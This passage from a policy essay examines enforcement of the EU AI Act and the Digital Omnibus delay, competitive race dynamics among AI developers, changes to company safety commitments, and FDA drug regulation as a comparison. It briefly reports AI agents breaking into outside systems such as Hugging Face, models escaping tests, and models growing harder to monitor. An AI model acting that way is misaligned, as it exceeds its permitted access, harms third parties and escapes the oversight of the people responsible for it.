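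- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model

Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

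California's SB 53 makes a developer follow whatever safety plan it wrote. The EU duty is to reduce the risk, so a company that follows a weak plan could still be in breach. But it is harder to check whether a company has met the EU duty, because fair-minded people can disagree about whether it has done enough.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to narrow that disagreement. It turns the Act's duties into more specific steps, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

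Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign, in summer 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

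Meta and Google have the same legal duties, but Google can point to the Code to show that it has met them, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are as good. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission also told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information. The Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's online text of the Act. The article doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments would presumably pay less, but a broken commitment could count against it.

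Signing therefore replaces a company's vague duty with specific promises that an official can check one by one. This adds little burden for a company that already planned to do the work, but one that hopes to do the minimum may prefer not to sign and instead argue about what the Act requires.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and has held them since 2025. Its formal powers are for cases where these discussions are not enough.

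| Step | When the Commission can take it | What protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | It needs the information to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation | The answers were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | It must give reasons, and the company can object to an outside expert who is not independent |
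| Required measures | The company must do something to meet its general duties, or an evaluation raised a serious concern about systemic risk | The company can offer commitments of its own |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" | The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts |
| Fine | The company broke the Act or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, time to reply, access to the file and court review |

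*Article 91* in the European Commission's text lets a company's lawyers answer an information request on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. It can be fined for such an answer even if its model is safe. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and may fine the company if it ignores that too.

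The EU goes furthest beyond the American rules in its powers to evaluate models. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, the AI Office can demand access to a model, but must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for a developer to learn the tests and prepare for them.

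Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can tell a company to fix its documentation or copyright policy without an evaluation. But it can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". So for the dangers that prompted the strictest duties, the Commission can require a specific safety fix only if the AI Office is able to carry out the technical test.

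A company with a systemic-risk model can offer to fix the problem itself, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. If the company then breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case, a sanction the promise would otherwise lack.

The Commission can take these steps out of order. Suppose it learned that Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the half-finished pathogen test, was about to launch in Europe. It could order the company to hold the model back before opening formal proceedings, if the matter was urgent, there was a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence pointed to a breach. Unlike a requirement for approval before sale, this power leaves Larkfield free to launch unless the Commission finds out about the problem and acts.

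The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to act. Each formal step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

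### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The Commission discussed the requests with reporters on 1 September, which some reports suggest was the date they were sent. The Commission did not name the companies that received them but said there were more than 30, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that a spokesman had given the same number on 26 August and said the companies were in the US, Europe and Asia.

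The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that they had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

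The copyright requests provide evidence about compliance. The duty to publish a training summary is among the easiest in the Act to understand, and it had applied for a year. Yet the Commission found more than 30 companies that either had not published a summary or had not replied to the Commission. It has not said how many fall into each group, so anywhere from a few to all of them may not have published one.

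### Questions about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Commission took a sharper tone in September. When asked about OpenAI's agents on the 11th, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall over specific incidents.

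On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests may not have been new, since Virkkunen said that month that they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which is almost exactly how she had described the August questions.

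The clearest follow-up came in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are better than a general request to describe safety measures, because a company has to give a number and explain what it changed.

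The Commission may still struggle to prove a breach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. OpenAI could also argue that it should not be fined for an incident in July, before the Commission had the power to issue fines.

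There are good replies to both points. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the public that same month. The Act's preamble also expects providers to manage systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle, and it would be odd if the exemption excused a company whose unreleased model was already attacking outsiders. The July date is a harder problem for the Commission, but it doesn't protect a company that gives misleading answers now or leaves the same weakness in place. My reading of the law can't settle this, and no court has ruled on it.

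### Thirty-six evaluators

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each of the 30 companies that received a request in August. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, which is only a guess, the unit could finish 24 a year, but nobody would be left to read the companies' answers. That might be enough to cover the handful of leading developers, but not every release.

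The 36 are only part of the AI Office. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists advises it, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in its headline that more staff were on the way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI rules, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers more than evaluation, so it is not directly comparable with the 36.

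The office has also opened three channels for reporting problems: one for complaints about AI systems, one for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and one for whistleblowers. Only whistleblowers can stay anonymous, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable source, since outsiders rarely find out when a company has skipped a test.

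In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers and politicians urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The second request seems more urgent, because a regulator that cannot check a company's answers has little basis for a recall or a large fine.

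### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules on models, the EU delayed another large part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software used in hiring, the subject of New York's law, as well as some uses in education, credit and policing. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026), in *European Legal Update*, give the new dates:

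| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus relaxed parts of the Act, but it left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place and added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

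The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the official case for delay. The technical standards for complying with the Act were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess products, so compliance was costing companies more than expected. The argument is fair, because a small manufacturer that redesigned its product in 2026 might have had to do it again once the standard appeared, and a duty to have a product assessed means little if nobody is ready to assess it. Some guidance is still unfinished. In November the Commission was consulting on a template for the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out.

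In September 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, 31 NGOs, including Article 19 and EDRi, asked it to implement and enforce the Act on time, as reported in Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. Delay harms people who are assessed by these systems. For example, a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will not have the protection that the Act originally promised. Delay also favours companies that did nothing over those that prepared, especially as the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the first deadline. It also gives companies reason to expect that an EU deadline may move if enough of the preparation runs late.

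The case for delay is strongest where a duty depends on a missing standard or assessor, and weaker for duties such as keeping records, which a company could have started on time. The Commission first proposed linking the delay to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for some systems. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same argument for delay in 2027.

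### Four months without a fine

By early December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, model evaluations, required measures or fines under its new powers over models. The lack of fines is almost no evidence about whether companies are complying, because the Commission would be unlikely to have finished a case by then even if every company were breaking the law.

The Commission's record under neighbouring laws suggests how quickly it might enforce the AI Act. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms since late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, that December, and issued its first fine, also against X, two years later. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million under the same law and Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It had opened both cases in March 2024, so each took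 about 28 months. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around May 2029, when the model would probably be long obsolete. Still, the fines show that the Commission is willing to penalise very large companies, including American ones.

The lack of formal proceedings is slightly more informative. The Commission had opened a case within four months under the Digital Services Act, but it had not done so under the AI Act, despite a year of talks with providers and several public incidents. The reason may be caution, a shortage of staff, or doubt about whether the AI Act covers tests. Companies may also have fixed problems when the AI Office asked, in which case enforcement would have succeeded without leaving a public record.

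Training summaries are public, so outsiders can already measure one change in conduct by counting how many providers had published one before 24 August 2026 and how many have done so since. If most of the missing summaries appeared within a few months, the requests probably worked without a fine. If they are still missing in mid-2027 and nobody has paid a penalty, companies will have good reason to treat the other requests as optional too.

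## Estimating what competition does to compliance

A company deciding whether to comply with a safety duty has to consider its rivals as well as its regulator, because testing a model takes time and a competitor that skips the test can launch first. This can create a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them complied, but each does better by not complying. Whether AI developers face this problem depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

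### A two-company example

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, has one rival, Penhallow. Both have promised to run the same pathogen test before their next launch, and each would earn $100 million if both ran it. Three other figures determine what happens if one of them doesn't:

- Skipping the test saves $5 million.
- An untested model is more likely to cause an accident, which costs its developer an average of $25 million in lawsuits and lost business.
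- A company that launches first because it skipped the test takes $40 million in sales from the other.

| | Penhallow tests | Penhallow skips |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | Larkfield $100m, Penhallow $100m | Larkfield $60m, Penhallow $120m |
| Larkfield skips | Larkfield $120m, Penhallow $60m | Larkfield $80m, Penhallow $80m |

Larkfield earns $20 million more by breaking its promise, whatever Penhallow does. Penhallow faces the same figures, so both break their promises, and each earns $20 million less than if both had kept them.

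A penalty, a shared deadline or a loss of customers can change Larkfield's best choice:

| Change | Larkfield's earnings if Penhallow tests | Larkfield's earnings if Penhallow skips | Larkfield's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m testing, $120m skipping | $60m testing, $80m skipping | Skip |
| Expected penalty of $30m for skipping | $100m testing, $90m skipping | $60m testing, $50m skipping | Test |
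| Shared release date that leaves time for the test | $100m testing, $80m skipping | $100m testing, $80m skipping | Test |
| Customers worth $30m leave a company that skips if its rival has tested | $100m testing, $90m skipping | $70m testing, $80m skipping | Do whatever Penhallow does |

The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that a breach leads to it. It must exceed $20 million to outweigh what Larkfield gains by skipping. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so Larkfield would still come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

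The shared date works without a fine because it removes the $40 million reward for launching first, though someone still has to enforce the date on both companies. It also depends on the developer paying for its accidents. If outsiders bore most of the harm and Larkfield's share was only $3 million, skipping the tests would earn it $102 million even with a shared date. Both companies would then prefer that neither tested, and only an outside rule would get them to test.

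The last row shows the case where a third of the departing business goes to the company that tested and the other departing customers put off buying. Larkfield should then test only if it thinks Penhallow is more likely than not to test too. If all the departing customers switched to the tested model, Larkfield would do better to test whatever Penhallow did.

### How the number of rivals and their knowledge affect risk

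Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

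Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their "enmity". When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But it also takes an extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. In both cases, no team gains by changing only its own choice, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

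With maximum enmity and μ set to 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually means more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

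Knowledge of capabilities adds risk because a leader that can see a close rival has reason to drop precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if enmity and μ are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

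In the model, risk increases when teams learn about each other's capabilities. SB 53 and the EU AI Act mainly require information about tests and safeguards, so the result does not show that disclosure laws make AI more dangerous. Published benchmark scores are closer to what the teams learn in the model. The model also assumes a single finishing line and leaves out customers, regulators and any later race.

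### When cooperation holds

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, accept that competition can produce a race to the bottom but are more hopeful about avoiding it. They point out that AI development may have no end point, and companies that compete repeatedly can reward a rival's cooperation or retaliate when it cheats. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, because a follower can learn from the leader's research.

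They reduce the decision to one inequality. A company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The other letters are the company's payoffs: *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only the company does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust (*p*) rises, as *a* or *b* rises, or as *c* or *d* falls.

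With the customer figures, *a* is 100, *b* is 70, *c* is 90 and *d* is 80, so Larkfield should test if *p* is above 50%. But with the original figures, testing is $20 million worse at every value of *p*. Even complete trust between the two companies would not make testing worthwhile, so meetings and pledges would achieve little until something changed the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think drug makers avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

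They acknowledge two weak points in their argument. If an agreement is unclear, a company can't tell whether its rival has broken it, which would be a problem for promises of "appropriate" testing. If AI progress becomes very fast, the race becomes more like a single contest, with less chance to punish cheating later.

### What companies changed, and the reasons they gave

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

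Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which makes part of OpenAI's promise depend on what its least careful rival does and lets OpenAI judge whether it has met the conditions. The public acknowledgement is still valuable because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI made any adjustment and compare it with the rival's release.

The news site The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure to launch could explain the shorter reviews, but so could automation. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models, while experts continued to do "deep dives". Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how long the experts had with each model and which tests they dropped.

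Anthropic made a larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

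Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The announcement by Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller list of reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold.
- The political climate was "anti-regulatory".
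- The safeguards for the most capable models were very hard to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The first reason would apply even to a company with no rivals. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise in anticipation of a race, so no rival's launch can be identified as the cause. It had also put an earlier set of safeguards in place alone, at what it called reasonable cost.

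Anthropic's explanation may well be sincere, but a company that found its promise too expensive could give the same explanation. Internal drafts would be better evidence, and so would later conduct, because a company that dropped a promise only because of its rivals should restore it once they make the same promise.

This is partly checkable because the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but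 won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment follows the same logic as the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. The second is a promise to cooperate if everyone else does, but it also requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one secretive company could prevent it from applying. None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a promise to pause is most likely to be tested. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

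The AI Safety Index reviewers named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The payoff table predicts that competitors will do this together. But all four companies also faced the same political climate and the same trouble with ambiguous tests, so the pattern can't show how much competition contributed. The reviewers did not name xAI, but this is only weak evidence of restraint because xAI has made few promises that it could withdraw.

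### Evidence that companies will bear the cost of safety

Rivals sometimes copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top" and thinks recruitment drives much of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he says, other companies became much more interested in that practice.

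The evidence on business customers is thinner. Amodei says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with them, and he has an interest in the claim. Askell and colleagues explain that the effect might be weak because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on other people. One very large customer, the Department of Defense, has fought Anthropic over the terms of use the company wanted. Better evidence would be contracts that require specific safety tests, or sales a developer lost because it skipped one.

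Delayed work is more convincing evidence, because the company gives something up. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That would add $20 million to $100 million of computing work, which is 20 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

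The slowdown followed the Hugging Face hack, when another accident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI. In the Larkfield example, this is equivalent to raising the $25 million figure. The slowdown was also brief for at least one product, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Earlier that month it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. The company was preparing to go public, so it had commercial reasons both to launch products and to look careful. A company that pauses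 general release may also still use a new model internally to speed up research.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and monitor these models for serious incidents, such as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the legislature was in the final days of its session and that OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its own models in training if the changes failed.

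Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents two ways to read the request. The evidence for each looks like this:

| | OpenAI learned from an incident | OpenAI wanted a barrier to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The request came a month after the Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in the law | OpenAI had already begun paying for safeguards that rivals might not have |
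| Cost | OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" | A large company can absorb those costs more easily than a small one |
| Past position | Its view could have changed because its own models had escaped | It lobbied against SB 53 and warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs |
| Evidence that would strengthen this reading | OpenAI monitors models in training even without a law | OpenAI pushes for the duties to cover smaller developers |

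Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could create a "moat" around established developers. He also thought such protections might be necessary.

The barrier argument is weak for most start-ups, because they fall below SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would become stronger if lawmakers lowered those thresholds. Currently, the amendment OpenAI requested would mostly affect its large competitors. Requiring a safeguard benefits a company that already pays for it, and also removes the advantage rivals get from skipping it. OpenAI's motive is therefore little evidence of whether the amendment is good.

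Its record is still a reason to watch what it lobbies for next. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation and later left OpenAI, objected that companies "can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails".

### Proposals for a shared slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Next Web reports that a signatory at Google DeepMind later said only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

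Company leaders took up the idea of slowing AI development in September. Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at an OpenAI staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that they coordinate with China. Gibson (2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*) reports that other company leaders backed the call, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

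Musk's support partly answers the question about xAI, but endorsing a slowdown doesn't burden a company until it has to delay something. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one lab would achieve little because "It would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic did commit to the first of Amodei's steps alone and has begun working with embedded evaluators.

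In November Amodei outlined a law that would apply to all frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Like the shared release date in the Larkfield example, the waiting period would reduce what a company gains by rushing, because its rivals would also have to wait.

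Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each increase. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own pauses hurt its competitive position. But the proposal does not set the first threshold or specify how a company would pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) points out. Without those details, nobody could tell whether a rival had complied.

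Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge is worth considering because Anthropic would help write rules that its competitors must follow. The waiting period is poor evidence of capture, since it would probably burden the leading developers most. A stronger worry is that a federal law could override stricter state laws. For that reason, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that an earlier leaked Anthropic bill was not clearly better than no law, even though he takes AI risk very seriously. Whether a final bill amounts to capture will depend on which state laws it overrides, whom it exempts and who checks compliance.

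Competition between governments makes enforcement harder because no regulator has authority over the US and China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each side respond to an accident, but it wouldn't penalize either side for skipping a test. OpenAI's Chris Lehane says open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. That is a serious argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one against a test that takes a few weeks.

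## Comparing with pharmaceuticals

Drug makers also race to launch first, but in the United States they can't get ahead by skipping the tests, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The FDA also enforces weaker duties, such as publishing trial results and finishing studies after launch. Its record of enforcing those duties is much closer to the enforcement record for AI rules.

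### How approval before sale arose

The 1906 Food and Drugs Act gave the government no authority to review a product before it went on sale, according to the standards body USP in *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Massengill had not tested the solvent, which was chemically similar to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II* of the FDA's history of the agency.

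The FDA assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case and found that Massengill had barely broken the law. The medicine contained exactly what the company said it did. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company's one offence was to call it an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol. A law that requires only accurate labels can't stop the sale of a correctly labelled poison. Similarly, California can't fine a developer under SB 53 for following a bad safety plan.

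Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 act since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Global Health NOW recounts that Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, did not trust the safety data and kept asking for more. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. To hold up approval, Kelsey only had to find the company's evidence inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, which she could not have done in 1960.

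Her refusal kept thalidomide out of pharmacies but not out of trials. About 20,000 US patients took it in an unregulated trial, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and officials linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring proof that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval, tightened control of trials and made companies report serious side effects after launch.

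### Why the burden of proof changes enforcement

If a drug maker finishes only half of a required trial, the FDA can see the gap in the file that the company has to submit, without a whistleblower or a subpoena. The company can't sell the drug until it fills the gap, and it loses revenue every week that it waits, so the FDA doesn't need to win a court case to enforce the requirement.

In the earlier example of two AI developers, Larkfield earned $120 million by skipping its pathogen test while its rival Penhallow ran it. If neither could sell an untested model, skipping the test would earn Larkfield nothing. No fine in the AI laws discussed so far comes close to cancelling out that $120 million.

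Drug approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In 2024 the FDA approved more than two-thirds of new drugs based on a single study, according to Stanford research summarised in KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). The research's senior author called this "concerning" because nobody had independently confirmed the findings. Companies also rely on outside laboratories, and in June 2026 the FDA warned that some of these were falsifying test data, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The external auditors in the White House accord on AI could be unreliable in the same way, since each company hires its own.

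### The sanctions, from inspection to prosecution

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA inspects the factories that make it. Its main sanctions, from mildest to most severe, are these:

| Step | What happens | Does the FDA need a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Inspectors hand the company a written list of problems | No |
| Warning letter | The FDA publishes a letter describing the violations and asks how the company will correct them | No |
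| Import ban | Officials can hold a foreign company's products at the border without examining each shipment | No |
| Seizure | US marshals take the goods | Yes |
| Court order | A judge tells the company to stop selling or to fix its factory | Yes |
| Prosecution | The company or its executives face fines, and individuals can go to prison | Yes |

The FDA can skip steps if the danger is serious. The import ban is unusually strong because officials can refuse a product that only appears to violate the law. A foreign manufacturer therefore has to show that it has fixed the problem before it can sell again. Warning letters are more routine. In July 2026, for instance, the agency sent them to several drug makers over manufacturing standards and to one company that had not properly informed people in a clinical trial, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent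 failure*.

FDA enforcement depends on inspectors, and DLA Piper's *FDA in focus* describes job cuts at the agency in 2025. If inspections fall, warning letters will probably fall too, even if factories are no cleaner.

### When the duty is only to disclose

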